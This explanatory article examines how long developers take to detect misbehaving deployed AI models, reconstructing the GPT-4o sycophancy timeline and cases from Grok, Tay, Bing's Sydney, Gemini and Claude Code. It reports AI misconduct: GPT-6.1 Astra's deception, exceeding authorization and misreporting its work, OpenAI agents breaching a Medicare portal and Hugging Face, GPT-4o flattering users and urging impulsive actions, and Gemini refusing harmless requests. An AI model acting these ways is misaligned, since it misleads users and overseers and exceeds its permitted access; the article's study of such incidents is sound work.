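# How long developers take to notice that a deployed AI model is misbehaving

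## What can go wrong after release, and who might notice

The detection lag of a deployed AI model is the time from when a fault first reaches users or outside systems to when staff who can act on it accept that it is real. Faults appear after release because developers keep changing their products, and because no test before release covers everything people will do with a chatbot or coding tool. Some faults cause obvious harm. Others are quality regressions, which are unintended declines in how well a model or product works, and these can be so slight that the people who encounter them attribute them to bad luck.

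Two incidents from the summer of 2025 differed widely in how visible the misbehavior was and how long it lasted. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok began to post antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Staff saw the posts the next morning, and the company disabled the bot after the change had been live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Anyone on X could read the posts, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described one of the threads as widely viewed. A month later, a bug began to spoil a small percentage of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each bad answer went to one customer, among many good ones. The bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according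 to Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025).

### What a deployed model consists of

When people use "Claude" or "GPT-5.6", they are using a system of four parts, any of which can introduce a fault.

The trained weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the network computes. Developers retrain them more often than model names suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch there, all under the same name. Each involved new post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes a model's tone and behavior. The model first learns from a set of ideal responses. Then it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The balance between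 these signals is easily upset. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattery, and agreement with whatever the user believes) in check.

The second part is the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training, and a single line can do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task required more. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude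 Code quality reports*.

The ordinary product code around a model controls how much of the conversation the model receives, which tools it can use and how long it reasons by default. Claude Code also had a bug in this code that spring. A routine was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it kept doing so on every later turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The bug did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software.

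The last part is the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run the weights and return the answers. Claude runs on three hardware platforms, and the bugs of 2025 were in this layer, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Engineers have strong reasons to keep changing this infrastructure, since running large models is expensive. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits lower prices to optimizations at every major layer of the company's stack, including inference (the running of the model). Such optimizations are not supposed to affect the quality of the answers, but a mistake in one can lower it.

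A user therefore can't learn much from a product's name. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT's paying users and announced the change in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). It kept the same name, although The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* pointed out that the old behaviour remained in two other OpenAI products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who senses a difference after an unannounced change has no version number to cite and no date to compare against. For the developer, a complaint that "the model got worse" could refer to any of the four parts, and an engineer who checks a working part will find nothing wrong. When users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were working properly,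 but the product was still at fault.

### How developers test a change

An evaluation is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a way of scoring the results. Developers run most evaluations "offline", on a candidate version that no customer has used yet. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran separate safety evaluations, which dealt mainly with malicious users and could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate version, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated scores missed.

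The company then ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version while the others kept the old one. It compared the groups on thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If users are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

In a staged rollout, the developer sends a slice of traffic to the new version, then a larger slice, and stops if something looks wrong. This limits how many people a fault can reach and leaves an unchanged group for comparison, but only while the developer waits at each stage. OpenAI began releasing its April 2025 update on a Thursday and had finished by the next day, which left little time for a slow-building problem to appear. A year later, after problems of its own, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that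 might reduce a model's intelligence, along with "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

All of these checks can pass a bad version, as they did with the GPT-4o update. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. People often enjoy agreement, so a test that counts approval tends to favor a flattering model. OpenAI had also used the same kind of clicks as a reward in training, so the test probably shared a bias with the model. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

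Developers can also miss a regression because their evaluations are too narrow. Anthropic tested its word-limit instruction for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and scored the results on a broader set.

### Why a fault looks like bad luck

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, the serving software usually uses those probabilities to draw one at random, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get a good reply one time and a poor one the next, even if nothing has changed. A faulty model fails somewhat more often than a healthy one, but both fail some of the time. If a healthy model fails at some task 10% of the time and a faulty one 12%, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model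 is faulty by only 1.2, which is almost no evidence of a fault.

Small tests have this problem too. AI Scroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* reports figures from MarginLab, an outside tracker of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which the pass rate of the model GPT-5.4 fell from 58% on 6 March to 50% on 9 March. The 95% confidence intervals were 44.2–70.6% and 36.6–63.4%. Those widths would be consistent with 50 tasks a day, which would mean a fall of four tasks, from 29 passes to 25. If the model had not changed and each task were an independent draw, a fall at least that large would appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. AI Scroll acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but still finds the direction worrying. The result gives little reason for worry, but also little reassurance, because a test this small would often miss a real fall of the same size.

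Complaints also vary by chance, since a product with many users always has some who think it has got worse. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Three separate changes had affected different portions of traffic on different schedules, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

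Outright failures are far easier to catch than poor answers. A failed request returns an error code, which software can count, and an alarm can go off when the count jumps. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, at a rate that reached around 10%, and that the company posted a public notice at 17:29. A poor answer produces no error code, so monitoring software records it as a successful request, and someone or something has to judge the text before it counts as a fault.

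### From onset to containment

An incident has six stages worth dating separately. The right-hand column of the table shows them for an outage on 22 September 2026, using times from Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Stage | Meaning | Outage of 22 September 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The faulty behaviour first reaches users or outside systems | 00:50 |
| First signal | The earliest report or measurement, inside or outside the company, that points to the fault | Not public; 00:57 at the latest |
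| Awareness | Staff able to act accept that the fault is real | Not public; 00:57 at the latest |
| Acknowledgement | The developer first states publicly that something is wrong | 00:57 |
| Diagnosis | The developer identifies the cause | 01:17 |
| Containment | Users stop being exposed, through a rollback (a return to an earlier version), a restriction or a withdrawal | 02:10 |

The detection lag, from the start of the problem to the company's awareness of it, was at most seven minutes in this outage. Repair took up most of the outage. Outsiders can't see when a company becomes aware of a problem, so they can usually give only a latest possible time, for which they tend to use the time the company acknowledged it.

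The recognition lag is the part of the detection lag between the first signal and the developer's awareness of the problem. Treating it separately helps distinguish two situations that need different remedies. When nobody has reported or measured the problem, the developer needs better instruments. But sometimes the evidence has already arrived, and staff do not yet believe it or the people who have it cannot act. More measurement may do little for a company that discounts complaints.

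The later stages do not always come in this order. A developer can contain a fault before diagnosing it, because it only needs to know that the new version is worse to go back to an earlier one. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o before working out the cause. Containment can also turn out to be partial. In the June outage, Anthropic announced a fix at 18:00 UTC, reported at 18:15 that two models were still returning errors, and gave 19:20 as the end of the incident.

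Developers give users much of the credit for first noticing problems. In its first public comment on the Grok posts, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it spot problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Anthropic thanked its community for detailed reports in 2025. In 2026 it wrote that people who used the tool's feedback command, or posted specific, reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find the faults. Companies have reason to be gracious when they apologize, but the 2026 statement is believable because Anthropic also admitted that its own checks had initially found nothing.

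Staff also use the developer's products, but not always the same version as the public. Many Anthropic employees had been using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company resolved to have more of them use the exact public build. Outside trackers and journalists can also report problems, but they depend on output they can see or reproduce.

### What the delay costs

A rough measure of the harm is the number of faulty answers that reach people:

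exposure = affected requests per day × days from onset to containment

Suppose a service handles 40 million requests a day, and a fault causes bad answers to 0.5% of them, or 200,000. Staff take 28 days to accept that the fault is real and one more day to roll it back, so users receive 5.8 million bad answers over the 29 days. Cutting the rollback from a day to ten minutes would prevent about 200,000 of these, or about 3%, while halving the detection lag to 14 days would prevent 2.8 million, or nearly half.

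Rollbacks can also be slow. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a fault in the default model could affect many people in even one day.

The formula assumes that a fault affects the same number of requests every day, which is often untrue. The Sonnet 4 bug grew worse from 29 August until the fix on 4 September. In such a case, the affected requests have to be added up day by day, and the last days before containment may account for most of the total. Late discovery then leads to more affected requests than the formula suggests. The total also doesn't show how the bad answers are distributed among users. Once the Claude Code caching bug occurred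 in a session, it affected every later turn of that session, so a fault in a modest share of all requests could disrupt a few customers' work for an afternoon without affecting anyone else. A count of requests doesn't measure severity either, because it gives a clumsy paragraph the same weight as an answer that encourages someone in a dangerous decision.

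## How to date an incident, worked through on ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Outsiders rarely get a dated log of an AI incident, so they have to work out the detection lag from release notes, users' posts, executives' remarks and whatever the developer publishes afterwards. These sources often disagree. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is a useful case to practise on because OpenAI published two postmortems (accounts of what went wrong) and its chief executive, Sam Altman, commented publicly during the incident.

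### The procedure

1. **Onset.** Find the first moment at which any user received the faulty version. If the developer released it in stages, use the start of the first stage.
2. **First signal.** Look for the earliest dated complaint, measurement or internal warning that pointed to the fault. An earlier one may always turn up, so a recognition lag calculated from this date is a minimum.
3. **Awareness.** Companies seldom publish this moment, so it needs an earliest and a latest time. Staff who open an investigation usually only suspect a fault, so the first sign of internal action gives the earliest plausible time. The latest is the public acknowledgement, or a fix aimed at the fault if that came first.
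4. **Containment.** Date the end of users' exposure, and date any partial measures separately.

An acknowledgement gives only the latest date by which a company knew about a fault, because the company may have known earlier and said nothing. Staff may want to reproduce the fault, prepare a fix or talk to lawyers first. This might take minutes or months, and you can't tell which from the public statement. A company that says it is "looking into reports" has admitted that the reports exist, but not that they are right.

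If a date is missing, the honest result is a range:

shortest lag = earliest possible awareness − latest possible onset

longest lag = latest possible awareness − earliest possible onset

Suppose a developer says it released a faulty version some time between 1 and 7 June, opened an investigation on 12 June and apologized on 20 June. The detection lag was between 5 and 19 days. Nothing in the evidence favours the midpoint, 12 days, over 6 or 18, so reporting it alone would only look more precise.

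Calendar dates are also coarse. An event on a Thursday and another on the following Sunday can be anywhere from just over two days to just under four days apart. Time zones can also change the date, since 11 p.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco in April is 6 a.m. on Monday in UTC, which status pages often use. This imprecision doesn't matter much for a lag of several weeks, but it matters for the GPT-4o incident.

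### When the flattery began

OpenAI's second postmortem, of 2 May 2025, gives two dates for the release. Its opening sentence dates the update to 25 April, but according to its timeline, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The onset is 24 April, because that is when the first users got the new version. OpenAI's public release note is also dated 25 April, so using it would make the lag a day too short.

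The release note was little help in finding the cause. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quoted the full note, in which OpenAI said it had improved how the model saved memories and solved scientific problems, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". The note did not mention the new training reward for thumbs-up clicks. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

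Two complications could push the onset earlier. The first is the A/B test that preceded the general release. By the literal definition, the onset is the start of the test, because that is when the fault first reached users. OpenAI gave no dates for the test, so this onset would be an unknown day before 24 April. The general release is the better starting point for most purposes, since the test exposed so few people. But a researcher measuring how long the fault was discoverable would include the test.

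An earlier update also complicates the dating. eWeek traced the problem to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 27 March, four weeks before the April update. Altman seemed to agree at least in part. In a 27 April post quoted by Fortune, he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". OpenAI's postmortems cover only the April update.

The rollback helps decide between these accounts. OpenAI returned to the version in use just before the April update and described its answers as more balanced. If the March update had caused most of the flattery, undoing the April update would have left most of it in place. This is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI was judging its own product. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was already somewhat too flattering in March and the April update made it much worse. Flattery is a matter of degree, and a fault of that kind may have no single moment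 of onset.

### When OpenAI knew

Altman first commented publicly on Friday 25 April, the day the rollout finished. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that someone on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and that Altman agreed and said he would fix it. That user could have had the April version for a day or so at most, so the word "lately" suggests that the complaint was partly about the version before it.

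By Saturday, The Decoder (2025) was reporting that Altman thought the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise. Meanwhile, dozens of people were posting examples on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Some had written prompts meant to sound unintelligent, and ChatGPT praised them anyway. This is much better evidence of a fault than praise for a sensible question, which a healthy model might also give. Even a few such answers should shift a reader's opinion a good deal, because a healthy model should rarely praise nonsense. Any user could run this test, which may be one reason the complaints became convincing so quickly.

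Asking the model itself was less useful. When BGR's writer asked GPT-4o about sycophancy, its first reply was a denial. A chatbot has no record of how it has been answering other people, so the denial was not evidence either way.

OpenAI's postmortem gives a later date for when the company noticed the problem than Altman's replies do. OpenAI wrote that staff spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that "by Sunday" it was clear the model was not behaving as they wanted. The postmortem doesn't mention that Altman, the chief executive, had agreed with a complaint on Friday.

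By a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI was aware on Friday 25 April, about one day after onset, because Altman was able to act and accepted that the model flattered people too much. But he may have seen the flattery on Friday as an irritating habit to correct in some later update, and the company may have accepted only on Sunday that this release was bad enough to withdraw, in which case the lag was about three days.

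The second reading fits what OpenAI did. The company has not reported taking any action against the flattery on Friday or Saturday, and it changed the system prompt within hours of deciding on Sunday that something was wrong. But the first reading is still useful because it explains the delay. For two days OpenAI knew what the fault was but underestimated how serious it was. Better tools for detecting flattery might not have shortened that delay, but a way to measure how much worse the flattery had become, or how it was affecting people, could have.

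The seriousness of the problem was easy to underestimate because most of the examples in circulation were funny, and people who receive bad personal advice are less likely to post it on Reddit as a joke. In its second postmortem, OpenAI wrote that besides complimenting people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company admitted that it had not been focusing on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

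### Why one company account is not enough

OpenAI published its first postmortem on 29 April and its second three days later, and the two give very different impressions of what the company knew. In the first, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said only in the second that testers had sensed something was off, that it had overruled them, and that none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy.

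OpenAI had weighed the testers' warnings before launch, so at least some people at the company must have known about them on 29 April. The staff who wrote the first post may have been in a hurry and not yet spoken to those people, or they may have preferred to leave the warnings out. Someone who dated the incident from that post alone would have concluded that there was no signal before release.

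The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good postmortem for a service outage. The second account deserves credit because OpenAI volunteered facts that made it look worse, and statements against a company's interest are usually more believable than excuses. But it is still a company's account of itself, and it omits both Altman's reply on Friday and the possible role of the March update.

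A careful reconstruction therefore checks the company's timeline against what people wrote at the time. Altman's posts and the press reports of that weekend are more useful than later recollections, because nobody could adjust them afterwards to fit the official story. It also helps to compare the company's public statements with its observed actions, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) did for OpenAI in July 2025, after a newspaper article about chatbots causing delusions in their users.

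None of these sources can show OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee raised an alarm on Thursday evening and OpenAI didn't write about it, outsiders would date the first signal after release too late. Regulators may be able to demand such records, but they define awareness in their own ways.

### When the exposure ended

The change to the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April was a partial measure. OpenAI said it was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but users were still talking to the same retrained model. OpenAI did not finish the full rollback until Tuesday 29 April, so containment came roughly five days after onset. If we use the later date for awareness, detection took about three of those days and restoring the old version took about two.

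The prompt change is worth dating separately because the rate of harm probably fell from that point. OpenAI did not publish how much it fell, so an estimate of total exposure has to treat Monday as somewhere between a fully faulty day and a fairly normal one.

### Whether the testers' warnings should start the clock

If the purpose is to measure how long the public was exposed to an undetected fault, the detection lag still begins on 24 April, because the testers gave their warnings before the model went into general use. Those warnings were the first signal, and they came before onset, so the whole detection lag was recognition lag. OpenAI had some evidence of the fault throughout that period.

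If the purpose is to judge how well OpenAI handles evidence, the lag should be measured from when the testers spoke. That makes it longer, but its exact length is unknown because OpenAI has not said when the testing took place.

| Start of the clock | If awareness came on Friday 25 April | If awareness came on Sunday 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' warnings, before release | More than 1 day | More than 3 days |
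| Start of the general release, 24 April | About 1 day | About 3 days |
| The earlier update, 27 March | About 29 days | About 31 days |

The best short answer is about one to three days from the general release, with a note that testers had misgivings earlier and that a milder version of the fault may have gone back to March. Combining the rows into "1 to 31 days" would be a mistake, because it would suggest an uncertain measurement of one thing when the rows measure different things.

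One could reasonably object to counting the warnings at all, because OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Testers could feel that something is off before almost any release, and in hindsight people remember only the warnings that came true.

The value of such a warning depends on how often testers also feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers voice vague unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%, which is easily high enough to justify another week of checks but too low to justify cancelling every update that makes a tester uneasy. OpenAI could not have estimated these percentages well from its own launches, because it had only five major GPT-4o updates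 to learn from.

In this case the testers' unease was also broadly about the right thing, since sycophancy is partly a matter of tone. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, although none of that research had become part of the launch process. So the testers' comments count as a first signal, though a weak one. OpenAI came to a similar view, writing that the testers had been "hinting at something important".

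The positive A/B test was a weaker counterargument than it looked, partly because people enjoy agreement. The test may also have been too short. A comment in Fortune suggested that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. If that is right, OpenAI would have needed a longer test to see the fault, because a short one mostly measures users' early reactions.

### What OpenAI changed, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

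OpenAI's most important promise in the second postmortem was to treat problems with hallucination (confident invention of facts), deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It committed to doing so on the basis of approximate measures or human judgment, even when an A/B test looked good. Previously, OpenAI had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress, and they did not directly block a launch.

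The company also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

Nearly all of this is about catching faults before release. The exception is the promise to announce updates, which could shorten a detection lag because users would know when to start looking for differences. It also makes the onset of an incident much easier to date. OpenAI did not promise to roll back faster, or to withdraw a model once complaints reached a fixed level.

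Sixteen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), it would go beyond what someone had asked for without checking back for directions.

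This is the kind of decision OpenAI promised in May 2025. The company had a model that was better in some respects, a planned release date and a behavioural problem, and this time it based its decision on the behavioural problem. The sycophancy episode may have changed how OpenAI launches models.

But the timing suggests a more recent cause. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and in July its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern about increasingly capable models to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might cross its critical threshold for hacking ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* also described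 the stricter safeguards of 2026 as a response to the Hugging Face incident. After those breaches, a model that exceeded its authorization and misreported its work would look alarming to OpenAI, whatever the company had learned from GPT-4o. The earlier promise may have made the decision easier, but there is no good evidence that it caused the decision.

The shelving also didn't test the hardest part of the promise, which is stopping a launch because experienced staff feel uneasy even though the numbers look good. That was the situation in April 2025, when the only evidence against release was some people's impressions. GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to stop because its numbers were bad. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions.

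The public never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so the fault had no detection lag among users. A fault in an unreleased model can still have an onset if the model's behaviour reaches outside systems during training or testing, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. EconoTimes reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses involving tools. For agents, the period in which a fault needs dating can therefore begin well before launch.

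### Dwell time in computer security

Whether three days is fast depends on the comparison. Computer security has a similar measure with a much longer history called dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends inside a victim's systems before anyone detects the intrusion. The median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to Fixed Intel. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

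The latest of these figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual survey by a Google-owned consultancy that investigates breaches. In 52% of its 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves. An outside party reported it in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. The median dwell time was 9 days for intrusions that victims found and 25 days for those that outsiders reported.

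This is probably a strong argument for internal monitoring, but the comparison is not a fair experiment. Some of the externally reported intrusions are ones that internal monitoring missed, and these may have had the most careful attackers, so they would have lasted longer under any system of monitoring. An AI developer comparing faults that its own alarms caught with faults that users reported would have the same problem.

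The overall median can also mislead. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, yet the median dwell time also rose. Mandiant attributes this largely to more cases of long-term espionage and of North Koreans obtaining IT jobs under false pretences, both of which had a median of 122 days. Defenders may therefore have got better at detection while facing more intruders who were skilled at hiding. Similarly, the average lag for AI incidents would rise if more of them were subtle quality regressions and fewer were public embarrassments, even if developers found each kind as quickly as before.

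Security investigators also sometimes cannot tell when an incident began. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware lasted nearly 400 days, while many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time anyone notices the intruder, the record of how and when it got in is gone. A developer that does not keep old prompts, code versions and samples of past answers could likewise find a fault in its model and be unable to say when it began.

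Both measures leave out cases nobody has found. Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody detected and asked it to investigate, so an attacker who is still undetected after three years does not appear in the median. The record of AI incidents is even more selective, because a detected fault usually has to become public before an outsider can date it. Companies write postmortems mainly about faults that many users have noticed, and those faults are likely to have short lags.

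GPT-4o's one to three days cannot be compared directly with Mandiant's median of 14 days. The GPT-4o figure comes from a single incident, and intruders try to stay hidden, whereas ChatGPT's fault was visible to a very large number of people. Testers had also recorded misgivings before the release, so noticing the fault within three days is less impressive than detecting a network intruder in that time.

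## Failures that spread on social media

Some faulty answers reach people other than the user because the chatbot posts in public or users share screenshots. Developers usually hear about these faults within hours or days, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's flattery. The table gives dates for eight other cases.

| Case | Onset | First known signal | First acknowledgement | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
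| Microsoft's Tay: offensive tweets | 23 March 2016 | Twitter users, within hours | 24 March | Offline within 24 hours |
| Bing's "Sydney": hostile replies | Early February 2023 (public release) | A tester in India, 23 November 2022 | By 16 February | Limits on chat length, February (partial) |
| Google's Gemini: inaccurate images of people | About 2 February 2024 | Social media users, by the week of 19 February | By 22 February | 22 February |
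| Google's AI Overviews: absurd search answers | Mid-May 2024 | Search users, about a week later | Late May | Piecemeal fixes, late May |
| Grok: "white genocide" replies | 14 May 2025, 3:15 a.m. | X users, the same day | 15 May | 14 May, within hours |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific | X users, by 8 July | 8 July | 8 July, 3:13 p.m. Pacific |
| Grok: sexualised images of real people | 20–24 December 2025 | A researcher and a journalist, May 2025 (similar images) | 3 or 14 January 2026 | 9 and 14 January (partial) |
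| Grok: gibberish | 19 August 2026 or earlier | Users of Grok Lite, 19 August | 20 August, if a chatbot's reply counts | Not public |

### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a young American, on Twitter on a Wednesday. Within hours it was repeating offensive messages and then composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft switched it off within a day and apologized on the Friday, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as BBC's *Tay* reported. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) mentioned that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. XiaoIce's use there was weak evidence of how Tay would fare among Twitter users trying to make it say something offensive.

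Deliberate abuse makes onset harder to define, because a weakness can exist for a long time before anyone exploits it. That gap was hours at most for Tay, but it may be much longer for Grok. On 11 August 2026, X users played a similar trick on Grok, which would publish offensive text from their own profiles when they asked it to repeat what was there, IBTimes UK (2026) reported. Exposure began when someone first tried this, but xAI could have found the weakness as soon as the code allowed it, and that date isn't public.

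Bing's chatbot seems to be another case of discovery within days. Microsoft released it in early February 2023, and by 16 February Reddit users had posted screenshots in which it insisted that the year was 2022 and told someone they had "not been a good user", according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023). It also told a New York Times journalist that he was not happily married. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* reported that Microsoft then limited how many exchanges a user could have with it.

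But a user in India had described the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, at least ten weeks before the release. Fortune (2023) found that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quoted a reply from the thread in which the chatbot rejected the user's feedback. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the exchange took place during a company test.

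Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they probably were, since a forger in November would have had to guess how Bing would sound in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020, though with earlier models. It also told Futurism that it had used insights from those tests in developing the new Bing. Public information does not show whether those insights left out the hostility or Microsoft knew about it and released the product anyway. Microsoft more likely had the warning and didn't recognize it, since there is no evidence that anyone able to act read the complaint.

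Microsoft has since taken the forum down, and Willison found only an archived copy of the thread. Without that copy, an outsider would date the first signal to February 2023 and conclude that Microsoft had no warning.

### Google's pictures and search answers

About three weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot gained the ability to draw people, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologized for the results in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had failed to account for requests where a range was wrong, such as pictures of a particular historical group. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

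The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February 2024, and Google switched off images of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google therefore acted within days of the uproar, but most of the three weeks of exposure had already passed. The fault appeared only for certain requests, and a single odd picture can look like a one-off mistake. Google has not said whether any of its staff noticed earlier. Raghavan also wrote that the model became overcautious "over time" but did not say whether this happened before or after launch, so the refusals may have started later than the inaccurate pictures.

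In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults). Raghavan made a narrower promise to the public, that Google would act whenever it identified an issue, which would not help it identify issues sooner.

Three months later, Google added AI Overviews, which are generated summaries, to search results for everyone in the United States. About a week after that, people began sharing absurd ones, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's *AI Overviews* says the company tested the feature before launch with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a portion of real search traffic. The best-known error was an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" A sample of typical queries was very unlikely to include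 that question, because practically nobody had asked it before. Almost all the web pages on the subject were satire, and the summary linked to one that a geological software company had republished.

Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, and that it had never shown the overviews that seemed to give dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. Fakes slow a developer down, because staff have to check that the product produced an answer before they treat it as a fault. They also make it easier for a company to dismiss critics it doesn't want to believe.

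In this case Google learned of the errors quickly. Its chief executive went on the defensive, according to Search Engine Roundtable, but the company also made more than a dozen technical changes within a couple of weeks. Google accepted that particular answers were wrong but denied that the product as a whole was bad, reporting that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had led to a violation of its content policies. That figure covers content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the policies, so it is a poor measure of how often the summaries were false.

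### Grok's changed instructions

Grok answers in public when people tag it on X, so a bad change to its instructions can show up in other people's feeds within minutes. One such change embarrassed xAI in February 2025, when Grok blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the company's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee.

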